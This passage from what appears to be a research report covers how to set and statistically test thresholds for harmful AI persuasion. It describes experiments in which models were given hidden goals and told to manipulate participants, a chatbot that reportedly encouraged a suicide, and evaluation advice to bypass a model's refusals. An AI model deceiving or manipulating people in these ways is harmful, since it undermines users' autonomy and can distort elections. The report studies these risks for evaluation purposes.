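When harm adds up person by person, the calculation is simpler because there is no margin to overturn. It starts with the largest acceptable total:

*required effect = acceptable extra refusals ÷ (people reached × share who act on their changed intention)*

In this worked example, a health agency will accept no more than 1,000 extra vaccine refusals, and half of the people an AI persuades against a vaccine go on to skip it. If 10 million people discuss the vaccine with the AI, the largest acceptable shift in opinion is 1,000 ÷ (10 million × 0.5), or 0.02 percentage points. If only 100,000 people do, it is 2 points. The limit depends on the number of people reached, so a popular assistant must meet a stricter limit than a niche product, even if both reach the same share of their country's population.

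The same calculation applies to financial harm. If an assistant's advice costs each of its 10 million users an average of £2, the total loss is £20 million. A regulator willing to accept a total loss of up to £1 million would have to set the limit at an average of 10p per user.

An average loss of £2 across 10 million users could mean that everyone loses £2, or that one user in a thousand loses £2,000. The total is the same, but few people would miss £2, while some of the 10,000 people who lost £2,000 might no longer be able to pay their rent.

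### Harm to a few people

Averages can completely hide harm to individuals. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that persuades its users to track calories. One user reaches a healthy weight, while another who is already underweight loses more weight.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to eating disorders, and a conversation with a model shifts their attitudes 30 points towards eating less but doesn't affect anyone else's. The average effect is 0.6 points, so the model would pass a test that allows an average shift of up to 3 points. But among a million users, 20,000 vulnerable people would have shifted by ten times that limit.

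A separate limit for vulnerable people would catch this if testers knew whom to include. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of the message among the things that make people easier to persuade. Someone can be vulnerable to bad financial advice after a bereavement but not a year later. Researchers also can't ethically expose people at risk to the harm in question, so the experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) use mild stand-ins for it.

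For the most severe outcomes, a limit on the number of cases makes more sense than a limit on the average effect. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after a six-week conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him to end his life. One such death would be unacceptable even though it would barely change the average effect across a million users.

### Outcome harms and process harms

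El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harms from process harms. Outcome harms, such as a changed election result or a refused vaccine, come from what people do or believe after they are persuaded. Process harms come from the way the persuasion works. In their scheme, rational persuasion, which offers people relevant facts and sound reasons, causes no process harm. Manipulation always causes some, because it exploits people's biases or misrepresents information in ways that undermine their ability to decide for themselves.

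Either method can cause outcome harm. For example, a parent persuaded by excellent arguments about nutrition might cook a meal containing something their child is allergic to, because neither the parent nor the persuader knew about the allergy.

El-Sayed and colleagues, a group led by Google DeepMind researchers, recommend paying more attention to the process of persuasion. They argue that people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is. If AI changed the result of an election, for example, the new winner's supporters would be glad, but the change would be objectionable because of how it came about, for instance through false claims or because one company's system gave millions of voters the same slanted advice. A developer can also check what a model writes before releasing the model, whereas what people do later has many other causes.

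Manipulation could lead to harmful outcomes because it makes people less able to choose well. If more frequent manipulation reliably had larger effects, developers could count manipulative statements instead of running expensive experiments on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested this link in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without telling it to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often a model manipulates may therefore be a poor guide to how much it affects people, so developers need to measure both.

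### Should true arguments count?

If a chatbot accurately explains a candidate's tax plan, says openly that it wants to win the user's vote, and succeeds, it is hard to say who has been harmed. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a standard view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. Election campaigns are meant to change minds this way. A threshold that counted every change of mind as harm would also penalise an AI that talked people out of false beliefs about vaccines.

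However, accurate statements can still mislead. One of the Facebook articles discussed earlier truthfully reported a death after a vaccination, but a reader could easily conclude from it that vaccines are more dangerous than they are. Someone who hears only true facts that favor one side can end up with a false picture. If one company's assistant gives the same one-sided selection of facts to a third of the electorate, the company gains a great deal of influence over the election result without the assistant saying anything false.

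Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, so the conversations in the British petition experiments, where the models hid their aim, would not qualify even if every claim had been accurate. The conversations in the election experiments met at least this condition, because participants knew the aim.

A threshold that excluded honest persuasion would need a way to distinguish it from manipulation, which El-Sayed and colleagues admit is hard to do in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. The AI conversations in the large British study of policy issues were also mixed. Inaccurate claims made up 16% of the total, but that figure isn't enough to work out how much of the effect came from them.

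An experimenter could compare a model that may say anything with a version that must state its aim and make only accurate claims, and count only the difference between their effects as harmful. But honesty may not make a model much less persuasive. In Britain, telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them only to persuade. If the honest version moved people by 10 points and the unrestricted one by 11, the harmful effect would be 1 point, which would fall below a 3-point threshold. Someone who objects to lies might accept that result, but someone who worries about concentrated political influence would not, and should count the full 11 points.

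For elections, counting the full effect seems the better default, because a changed vote counts the same whether true or false arguments changed it. A large effect from honest persuasion should prompt a closer look at who controls the model and whether it argues for one side, but should not by itself count as proof of wrongdoing.

### Manipulation at any size

Some philosophers object to any threshold for manipulation because they regard manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, which means that it is always wrong to some degree, although other considerations can outweigh that. On this view, a chatbot that lies to a user to win a vote wrongs that user even if the lie fails. A developer who proves that its model's lies change nobody's mind has therefore not shown that the model wrongs nobody.

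Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Their study also measures lesser effects, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

A size threshold is compatible with the philosophers' objection if it is used for triage, to decide which models need further testing, restrictions or a delay before release. A safety team with time to investigate only three models out of 20 can sensibly start with those likely to do the most damage. If a lower-priority model lies, that is still unacceptable, and the developer should still fix it.

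This reply depends on people using the threshold as intended, but a company has an obvious reason to announce that its model "passed" without saying what the test covered. A separate rule against manipulation would reduce that risk. The developer would test for deceptive and exploitative techniques and correct any it found, even if the model's persuasion effect was zero. It would use the size threshold to decide how urgently a persuasive model needs other safeguards.

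## What else could the threshold be measured against?

A threshold derived from harm depends on guesses about reach, persistence and how close future elections will be. Alternatives include comparing AI with the people and adverts that already persuade voters, comparing what each method costs, asking experts or citizens what they would accept, or using the smallest effect that a study could detect. None of these gives a stable number. A threshold based on cost, for example, can range from 0.05 to 36 percentage points, depending on the assumptions. If the threshold is the point where AI persuades better than people do, AI has already passed it, because it has beaten even elite debaters in text conversations.

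### What campaigns and adverts already achieve

Democracies already tolerate canvassers, leaflets and television adverts. If AI persuades voters no more than these do, it is arguably no more dangerous, at least per person reached.

Campaigns move voters very little just before a general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field studies, in most of which a real campaign contacted randomly chosen voters. In general elections, contact during the last two months raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one vote for every 800 people. Kalla and Broockman then added nine studies of their own, mostly of doorstep conversations. With the relevant ones included, personal contact had an average effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to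 1.66).

The benchmark changes with the timing and the type of election. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect immediately, it averaged 2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.5). When researchers measured the effect of early contact later, it averaged −0.6 points (−2.5 to 1.4). Most AI experiments also measure opinions straight after the conversation, so 2.1 points may be a fairer comparison for them than 0.13.

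In ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). A threshold based on existing campaigns would therefore allow larger effects on ballot measures than in general elections. That seems backwards, since the Massachusetts experiment suggests that AI also moves people much further on unfamiliar ballot questions than on presidential candidates.

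A skilled campaign can also do better than the average. In a briefing on the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained it an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether to compare AI with an ordinary campaign or a skilled one.

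Adverts give a similarly low figure. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people for their paper *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In each of 29 weeks, some participants watched campaign adverts and others watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advert moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale (about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100). It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected eight errors in the paper, but these averages still stand.

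By this standard, AI's persuasive effect was unremarkable in the 2024 presidential race. On the earlier estimate, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models each moved people by about 1.4 attitude points, close to the 1.2 for a single advert. The comparison is only rough, because favourability and a choice between two candidates are different outcomes. Coppock and colleagues also measured the effect of one more advert in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands. They point out that such small effects could matter a great deal if they add up over many adverts.

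Applying a benchmark from real campaigns to a survey experiment would be a mistake. The adverts' effect of 0.7 points in a survey is about five times the 0.13 points for campaign contact in the field, so an ordinary advert could exceed a limit of 0.13. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) likewise found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote in a field experiment on digital adverts with more than 1.1 million views. If an AI conversation lost the same share of its effect outside the survey as the median expert expected adverts to lose, a 2-point effect would shrink to about 0.3 points, well within the range for campaign contact.

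### AI against human persuaders

Experiments that test AI and people under the same conditions avoid this problem. Until recently, they suggested that the two were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). With a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half an attitude point, and the top of the interval is 2.3 points.

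That average is a poor guide to current models. Of the 12 comparisons in the analysis, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Two measured how persuasive people thought a message was, which Chen and colleagues note rarely correlates with how much it changes minds. The results also varied much more than would be expected by chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the type of model, the format and the subject, but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few to separate these influences reliably.

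The 2026 experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave human persuaders a much better chance. AI systems and humans each tried to change participants' views on ten British policy issues, in 16,088 conversations including those in the control group. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary survey participants, and others had finished at the top of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

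The table shows effects in attitude points compared with a neutral chat, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
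| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not significant.

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to replies of human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). A developer could therefore reduce a model's persuasiveness to that of a skilled person by making it write less, without changing the model itself.

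AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and AI increased it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p). AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, so much of its advantage came from larger donations.

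The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), leaving AI with an advantage of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). If the threshold were a 3-point advantage over people, AI would have exceeded it on the day of the conversations but not at the follow-up. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations when participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

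This follow-up also bears on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. AI kept 14% of its effect, even though most participants had waited more than five months. In the earlier British experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and fading at that rate would have left only about 1% after five months. The comparison is rough because the models and issues were different, but it suggests that the fading slows down and that part of the effect may last.

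Based on the results in the table, the limit could be the effect of an ordinary person (4.7 points) or of a coached debater (9.7 points). AI exceeds both, so neither would help a developer tell current models apart.

Being only as persuasive as a person wouldn't make an AI safe, either. The canvassers in the study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. An assistant that held a million conversations a day would reach that number in about 15 minutes. If AI talks with people whom no canvasser would have visited, its whole effect is new. The difference between the AI's effect and a human persuader's is the right measure only when the AI replaces that person.

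### What a vote costs

AI that is no more persuasive than an advert can still persuade more people if it is cheaper. For example, at prices close to the estimates by Chen and colleagues, a campaign with $1 million would gain 10,000 votes from adverts at $100 per vote, or 20,000 from a chatbot at $50 per vote.

The campaign can spend its whole budget on the chatbot only if enough people will talk with it. Suppose it can recruit only 110,000 people, and every hundred conversations gain five votes. The chatbot brings in 5,500 votes for $275,000. Spending the remaining $725,000 on adverts brings in another 7,250, for a total of 12,750. The chatbot's lower price per vote increases the total by about a quarter instead of doubling it.

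A campaign with $275,000 or less would still get twice as many votes for its money, so a low price helps small campaigns most. *Tailored Truths* (2025) argues that cheaper AI persuasion gives small political groups and businesses a tool they could not otherwise afford, and that they could use it in local contests such as council elections, where turnout may be only about 15%.

But small elections also have fewer people to recruit. Suppose 3,000 people vote in a town and the leading candidate is 30 votes ahead. Sixteen people switching sides would reverse the result, which would cost $800 at $50 per vote. The paid Meta campaign produced one conversation for every 113 people who saw its invitation. At that rate, inviting all 3,000 voters would produce about 27 conversations and gain one vote. A group that could text or visit the same voters repeatedly might do better, but its costs would rise.

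To turn cost into a threshold, one can calculate the effect at which AI becomes as cheap as existing methods:

*break-even effect = cost per conversation ÷ cost per vote by existing methods*

If a conversation costs $2.50 and adverts cost $100 per vote, the break-even effect is 2.5 percentage points. But if adverts work as well in real life as the median expert expected, a vote costs about $7, and the break-even effect rises to 36 points. An assistant that people already use has no recruitment costs, and running the model in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost about five cents per conversation. At that price, the break-even effect is 0.05 points if adverts cost $100 per vote and 0.7 points if they cost $7.

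Even a reliable break-even figure would only show when a campaign has a reason to switch to AI, not how much harm the switch would do. Cost is more useful for predicting who will use a persuasive model and how widely, and a threshold based on harm would depend on both.

### Asking people what would matter

Doctors also have to decide whether a treatment's effect is large enough to be worthwhile. They can use the minimal clinically important difference, which is the smallest change that patients consider beneficial. The depression study described earlier used this approach.

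Patients can judge whether they feel less depressed, but people have difficulty judging whether persuasion has harmed them, because someone who has changed their mind usually thinks the new opinion is correct. In the 2026 experiments against human persuaders, participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. If millions of small shifts change who governs, the harm also affects people who never talked with the AI.

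Experts can take this wider view, but they may not agree. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 of them about the real-life effect of adverts, the highest estimate was 60 times the lowest. A field experiment could in principle settle that question, but no experiment can settle how much influence is acceptable, so experts may well disagree even more about that. They also have no special authority to decide it for everyone else.

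Citizens have a better claim to decide, but they have to be asked a question they can answer. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) surveyed people in the United States and Britain using short scenarios. In two of them, a human campaigner or an AI chatbot uses persuasion techniques to change the participant's mind on an issue the participant named. Comparing the answers can show whether people object more to the AI, but their opinions about one conversation don't show how large a shift across the country they would tolerate.

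Few people could say whether a shift of 2 attitude points is too much. They could more easily say what chance they would accept of one company's AI changing who wins an election. Their answers would supply the accepted level of risk that the harm-based method needs, and researchers could convert them into an effect per conversation with the method in the previous section. The question shouldn't reveal which party would benefit, because people may be more forgiving of an AI that helps their own side.

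### The smallest effect a study could find

Researchers often base the size of a study on the resources available. The team that tested AI against debaters and canvassers reported recruiting as many people as the participant pool, schedule and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders. Judging by the width of their interval, they had about an 80% chance of detecting an AI advantage of 2.1 points over the elite debaters.

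If the threshold were the smallest advantage a study could detect, a team that could afford fewer conversations would get a more lenient threshold. With a quarter as many conversations, the smallest detectable advantage would roughly double to 4.3 points, even though AI would be just as persuasive.

Research on canvassing shows how far a threshold based on resources can move. Before Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies, the combined evidence on personal contact close to a general election could reliably detect an effect of about 4.8 points, and afterwards it could detect one of about 1.5 points. The threshold would have become about three times as strict because two political scientists had collected more data, even though canvassing itself had not changed.

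If a 1-point shift would be harmful but a developer can afford only a study that detects shifts of 4 points or more, the developer needs a bigger study or has to admit that it doesn't know whether the model is safe. Raising the threshold to 4 points would only hide the fact that the study could miss a harmful shift.

### When the baseline moves

A developer could also compare each new model with its predecessor. The argument for this is that holding back a new model prevents only the harm it would add. If people can already use a model that moves opinions by 10 points, releasing one that moves them by 10.5 changes little.

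If each model is compared only with the previous one, small increases can add up. Suppose a new model can be released if its measured effect is less than 2 points above its predecessor's. In the British experiments of 2025, four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 8.5, 8.6, 10.5 and 11.8 points. The increases were 0.1, 1.9 and 1.3 points, so all three later models would have passed, but the last was 3.3 points more persuasive than the first. These estimates come from separate experiments, and a strict equivalence test might have blocked the model with the 1.9-point increase. But even a strict test would let the total keep rising if the studies were larger or the increases smaller.

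Human benchmarks can move too. After studying the AI that had beaten them, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation. If campaigners learn from AI in the same way and become more persuasive, a rule that compares AI with people will allow more persuasive AI. Comparisons with "existing campaign methods" will have the same problem as more campaigns use chatbots, because those methods will then include AI.

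A fixed baseline avoids this. A developer can compare every model with a neutral conversation, set a limit on the total effect, and still report how much each release adds. An old model could also serve as the baseline, but only while the developer can still run it. The developer should repeat the comparison with new participants each time, because the public may become more wary or more trusting of chatbots, and an effect measured in 2025 may not describe how people respond to the same model several years later.

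## How would a study show that an effect is below the threshold?

A study can show that a persuasion effect is below the threshold if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies below it. Whether a developer can afford such a study depends mostly on how low the threshold is. If a model changes no votes, a study needs about 190 people per group to rule out an effect of 15 percentage points, and about 476,000 per group to rule out one of 0.3 points. If the model's true effect exceeds the threshold, a larger study will only make that clearer.

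Even a huge study can wrongly put a model's persuasive effect below the threshold if participants are inattentive or the testers don't get the model to argue as well as it can.

### The two one-sided tests

Suppose a developer sets a bound of 3 attitude points, and a study has 2,000 people talk with the model and another 2,000 have a neutral conversation. The standard deviation is 25 points, and the model's group ends up 1.2 points higher on average. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would vary by chance from study to study, is 25 × √(2 ÷ 2,000), or 0.79 points.

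Schuirmann's procedure compares the estimate with a limit on each side of zero:

- In the upper test, the null hypothesis is that the true effect is 3 points or more. The estimate is 1.8 points below that limit, or 2.3 standard errors. If the true effect were 3 points, chance would produce a result this low only about 1% of the time.
- In the lower test, the null hypothesis is that the true effect is −3 points or less. The estimate is 4.2 points above that limit, or 5.3 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

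Both p-values are below 5%, so the developer can conclude that the true effect is between −3 and 3 points. Running several tests usually requires a stricter standard for each, because every test is another chance of a false result. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) explain in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* that a stricter standard isn't needed here, because the developer has to pass both tests to make the claim.

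A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. It extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.1 to 2.5 points. It leaves out 5% on each side, so it lies between the two limits exactly when both tests succeed at the 5% level.

For a model that argues for a fixed position, only the upper test matters. If the model irritated people so much that they moved 5 points the other way, it would fail the lower test, but that would not make it dangerously persuasive. Drug regulators often use one-sided tests too. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how a company can show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, without having to rule out that it is better.

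A study of an ordinary assistant needs to test both the upper and lower limits if nobody knows which party the assistant favours. If the assistant has no effect, a study needs about a quarter more people to have a 90% chance of passing both tests than to have the same chance of passing the upper test alone.

### Below, above or inconclusive

A model can fail an equivalence test because it is too persuasive or because the study was too small to show whether it is. In the invented studies at the start of the report, study C failed because its effect was too large, and study A because it had too few participants.

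Isager and Fitzgerald's method separates these cases. Applied to an upper bound, it gives three possible verdicts:

- The effect is below the bound if the whole 90% interval is below it.
- The effect is above the bound if the whole 95% interval is above it.
- Otherwise the study is inconclusive.

Isager and Fitzgerald use the wider interval for the "above" verdict because their method has a bound on each side of zero, which creates two ways to wrongly call an effect large. They also warn against the common shortcut of treating an effect as large if it differs significantly from zero and fails the equivalence test. For example, if the study of 4,000 people had found an effect of 2 points, the 90% interval would have been 0.7 to 3.3. The model would clearly have had some effect, but the study couldn't have shown whether that effect was above or below the bound.

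After an inconclusive result, the developer can recruit more people, but it should plan for this beforehand. If it checks the data after each of five batches and stops as soon as the model passes, it more than doubles the chance of clearing a model whose true effect is exactly at the bound. The FDA accepts trials that add participants after a planned interim check. Until the result is clear, the developer should treat the model as not having passed.

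### How many people a test needs

The number of people required in each group is:

*n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × SD² ÷ bound²*

SD is the standard deviation. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose effect is at the bound to 5%, and the 1.282 gives a model with no effect a 90% chance of passing. For a choice between two candidates, each person's choice is scored as 0 or 100, so SD is 50 points when the electorate is evenly split.

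The table applies the formula to three bounds from the earlier calculations, for leads of 1 or 0.1 points and an AI that talks with 10% or 50% of voters.

| Bound on the vote-switch effect | People per group, no true effect | The same, adjusted for earlier vote intention | People per group, true effect half the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 190 | 56 | 760 |
| 3 points | 4,760 | 1,400 | 19,000 |
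| 0.3 points | 476,000 | 140,000 | 1.9 million |

The third column shows how much researchers gain by asking people about their vote before the conversation. Most of the variation in final answers arises because people already supported different candidates. If researchers adjust for the earlier answers, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two answers. If 8 people in 100 change their answer in an evenly split group, r is about 0.84, and the study needs 29% as many people. The adjustment helps less when earlier answers predict the outcome poorly, as they may when the outcome is signing a petition.

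The last column is less encouraging because a study has to distinguish the model's true effect from the bound, so the formula should divide by the square of the gap between them. If the bound is 3 points and the true effect is 1.5, the gap is half as large as it would be with no effect, and the study needs four times as many people. A developer that expects its model to have some effect should plan for the larger sample, or it will probably get an inconclusive result.

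Loose bounds are easier to test. A well-funded team could test a 3-point bound, but the 0.3-point bound is beyond the largest studies so far. The 76,977 responses in the British experiments on policy issues, split into two equal groups, would be enough to test a bound of about 1.1 points on vote choice, or 0.6 with the adjustment. Even Facebook's 2010 turnout experiment, with a standard error of 0.17 points, could reliably have ruled out only effects of 0.5 points or more.

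### When a larger study won't help

More participants narrow the interval around the true effect, whatever its size. In the British experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 attitude points, with an interval from 7.8 to 9.4. With a hundred times as many people, the interval would be about a tenth as wide. If the estimate stayed at 8.6, the interval would run from 8.5 to 8.7, and the model would still fail a 3-point test.

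The strictest vote bound, 0.3 percentage points, has the same problem. In the American and Canadian experiments, the share choosing a candidate rose by at least 1.4 points after people talked with an AI promoting that candidate. If even part of that rise is true vote switching, the effect is well above the bound. Showing that a model with a 2-point effect exceeds the bound takes about 18,000 people per group, compared with 476,000 to show that a harmless model is below it.

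With a bound that strict, a developer has little reason to test whether a strong model can persuade when instructed to, because it almost certainly can. The developer would learn more by testing whether the assistant persuades people in ordinary use, or whether a safeguard such as refusing to campaign for candidates reduces the effect enough.

### How drug regulators justify a bound

When an effective drug for a serious illness already exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical. A company therefore compares its new drug with the existing one and has to show that any loss of benefit is smaller than a fixed margin. The FDA derives this margin in two steps. The first gives M1, the whole benefit of the existing drug, which the company estimates from earlier trials. The second gives M2, the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept.

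The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials suggested that the existing treatment, streptokinase, cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points, and the FDA used this more cautious figure as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which set M2 at 1.05 points. In its trial of reteplase, the company ruled out an increase in deaths of that size compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

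A persuasion bound can follow the same two steps. Suppose researchers estimate that an effect between 3 and 5 points would overturn a typical lead, and they take the cautious end, 3 points. A regulator then decides that one model may account for at most half of that effect, and sets the bound at 1.5 points. This keeps statisticians' disputes about the 3-point estimate separate from voters' objections to the regulator's choice of one half.

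The choice of half deserves some suspicion, though, because it partly reflects how large a trial companies can practically run. The FDA admits that it often settles on half partly because keeping more of the benefit would require impractically large trials.

The company also has to fix the margin before the trial, although the FDA allows some judgement when a drug narrowly misses it. A drug shown to keep 48% of the benefit instead of the required 50% may still be acceptable. But the FDA is much stricter about M1, because a drug that might have lost the whole benefit might not work at all.

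The 2016 guidance covers whether drugs work but not whether they are safe, so the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) is a closer precedent for ruling out harm. It told companies to compare rates of heart attack, stroke and death from heart disease between people taking a new diabetes drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of the two risks had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval to show that the ratio was below 1.3.

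Passing this test was not always enough. The FDA said an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the interval ended below 1.8. A persuasion test could include the same condition, so that evaluators would examine more closely any model that passes with an estimated effect just below the bound.

The guidance doesn't explain why the FDA chose 1.8 and 1.3. In a later draft, the FDA no longer asked every company to rule out a specific degree of heart risk, and proposed broader safety evaluations instead. A regulator that set a persuasion bound might also want to revise it as evidence accumulated.

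### Could the study have found persuasion?

Careless work usually makes it harder to find a difference between two groups. That hurts a company running an ordinary trial to show that its drug works, but it helps a company running an equivalence test, where a small difference is the result it wants. The FDA therefore warns that sloppiness can produce a false finding of non-inferiority.

Participants who leave early can make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a model moves people by 4 points, but 30% of those assigned to it close the window before it makes an argument. The average effect across everyone assigned is then 2.8 points, just below a 3-point bound. The bound should apply to the people who have the conversation, since reach counts only them. Dividing 2.8 by 0.7, the share who stayed, recovers the 4 points, as long as the people who left were unaffected. The interval around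 the estimate should also be divided by 0.7.

The best safeguard is a positive control, a third group that talks with an AI already known to be persuasive. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends a similar check for drug trials in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). A trial with a new drug, an existing drug and a placebo can show directly whether the existing drug works about as well as it did before. If it doesn't, the trial may be unable to detect differences at all.

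In a persuasion study, the positive control could be a conversation with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people in Britain by 8.6 points. If GPT-4o moved the new participants by only 3 points, a finding that the new model moved them by 1 point would be weak evidence that the new model's effect is small. About 200 people per group are enough to show that an 8-point effect is above zero, but showing that it is above 5 points, and so roughly as large as expected, takes nearly 1,500 per group. The developer should say in advance what result the positive control must achieve for the study to count.

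This check is necessary even when past studies have succeeded. The FDA notes that even well-run trials of treatments for depression often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no effect, although all the others favoured aspirin.

A positive control shows that the participants could be persuaded, but not that the new model was as persuasive as the testers could have made it. Since the prompt alone can determine whether a model passes, testers should try several prompts in a pilot study and then use the most persuasive one on new participants. If the model refuses to argue for a candidate, they should also test it with the refusal removed or bypassed, unless they are confident that users can't do the same.

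Other people may still find a way to make the model more persuasive after release. Having a second model pick the most persuasive replies raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. A developer that releases a model's weights, which lets anyone modify it, could allow for this by subtracting 3 points from the bound, so a 9-point bound would become 6 points for the test.

A persuasion study should also include undecided voters and unfamiliar issues, not only famous candidates. The FDA similarly wanted diabetes trials to include older and sicker patients because they would probably take the drug.

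Finally, the study should measure an outcome as close as possible to the behaviour that matters. The petition experiments showed that an attitude effect below the threshold doesn't rule out an effect on signing. Testing signing directly doesn't take an especially large sample. If 12% of people would sign without persuasion, the standard deviation is about 32 percentage points, and showing that the effect is below 3 points takes about 2,000 people per group. Vote choice is harder to measure because the ballot is secret, so researchers have to rely on what people say. In the United States, they can check turnout against public records, as the Facebook researchers did.

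### Many models, topics and groups of people

A developer that tests many models has many chances to clear one by mistake. If 20 models had true effects exactly at the bound, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test would be 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of models. With 20 models and a 3-point vote bound, that raises the number of people needed per group from 4,760 to about 9,300. The FDA likewise says that drug trials with several endpoints or doses may need wider intervals. The same correction should cover prompts, versions and outcomes if the developer could use a pass on any one of them to claim that its model is safe.

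When one model has to pass on every topic, extra topics don't make it easier to pass, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary. But a harmless model may well fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is only 35%. Raising the 35% to 90% would take about 8,700 people per group on each topic.

A developer that prefers to make a claim about the average topic needs to test enough topics as well as enough people. Suppose the model's effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even with unlimited participants, a study of ten randomly chosen topics could reliably rule out only average effects of 3.7 points or more, because the model might happen to be less persuasive than usual on those ten. With 707 issues, the number in the British experiments, the limit would fall to about 0.4 points.

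Even a precise estimate of the average effect leaves the effects on individual topics uncertain. If the average effect is 1 point and the standard deviation between topics is 4, the model moves people by more than 3 points on about three topics in ten. The developer therefore has to say whether its bound applies to the average or to each topic. The FDA draws a similar distinction for drugs, and notes that an interval for the result of a single new trial is much wider than one for the average effect.

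To rule out an effect in a subgroup, a study needs enough people from that subgroup. An attitude study with a 3-point bound needs about 1,190 people per group. If 2% of them are vulnerable to eating disorders, each group contains about 24 such people, which is enough to reliably rule out only shifts of 21 points or more among them. For diabetes drugs, the FDA asked companies to explore differences by age, sex and race where possible. A persuasion study could name a few important subgroups in advance and recruit extra people from each. It could also check other subgroups for large effects, as long as it treated any it found as a reason for a follow-up study and treated finding none as inconclusive.

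### The Bayesian alternative

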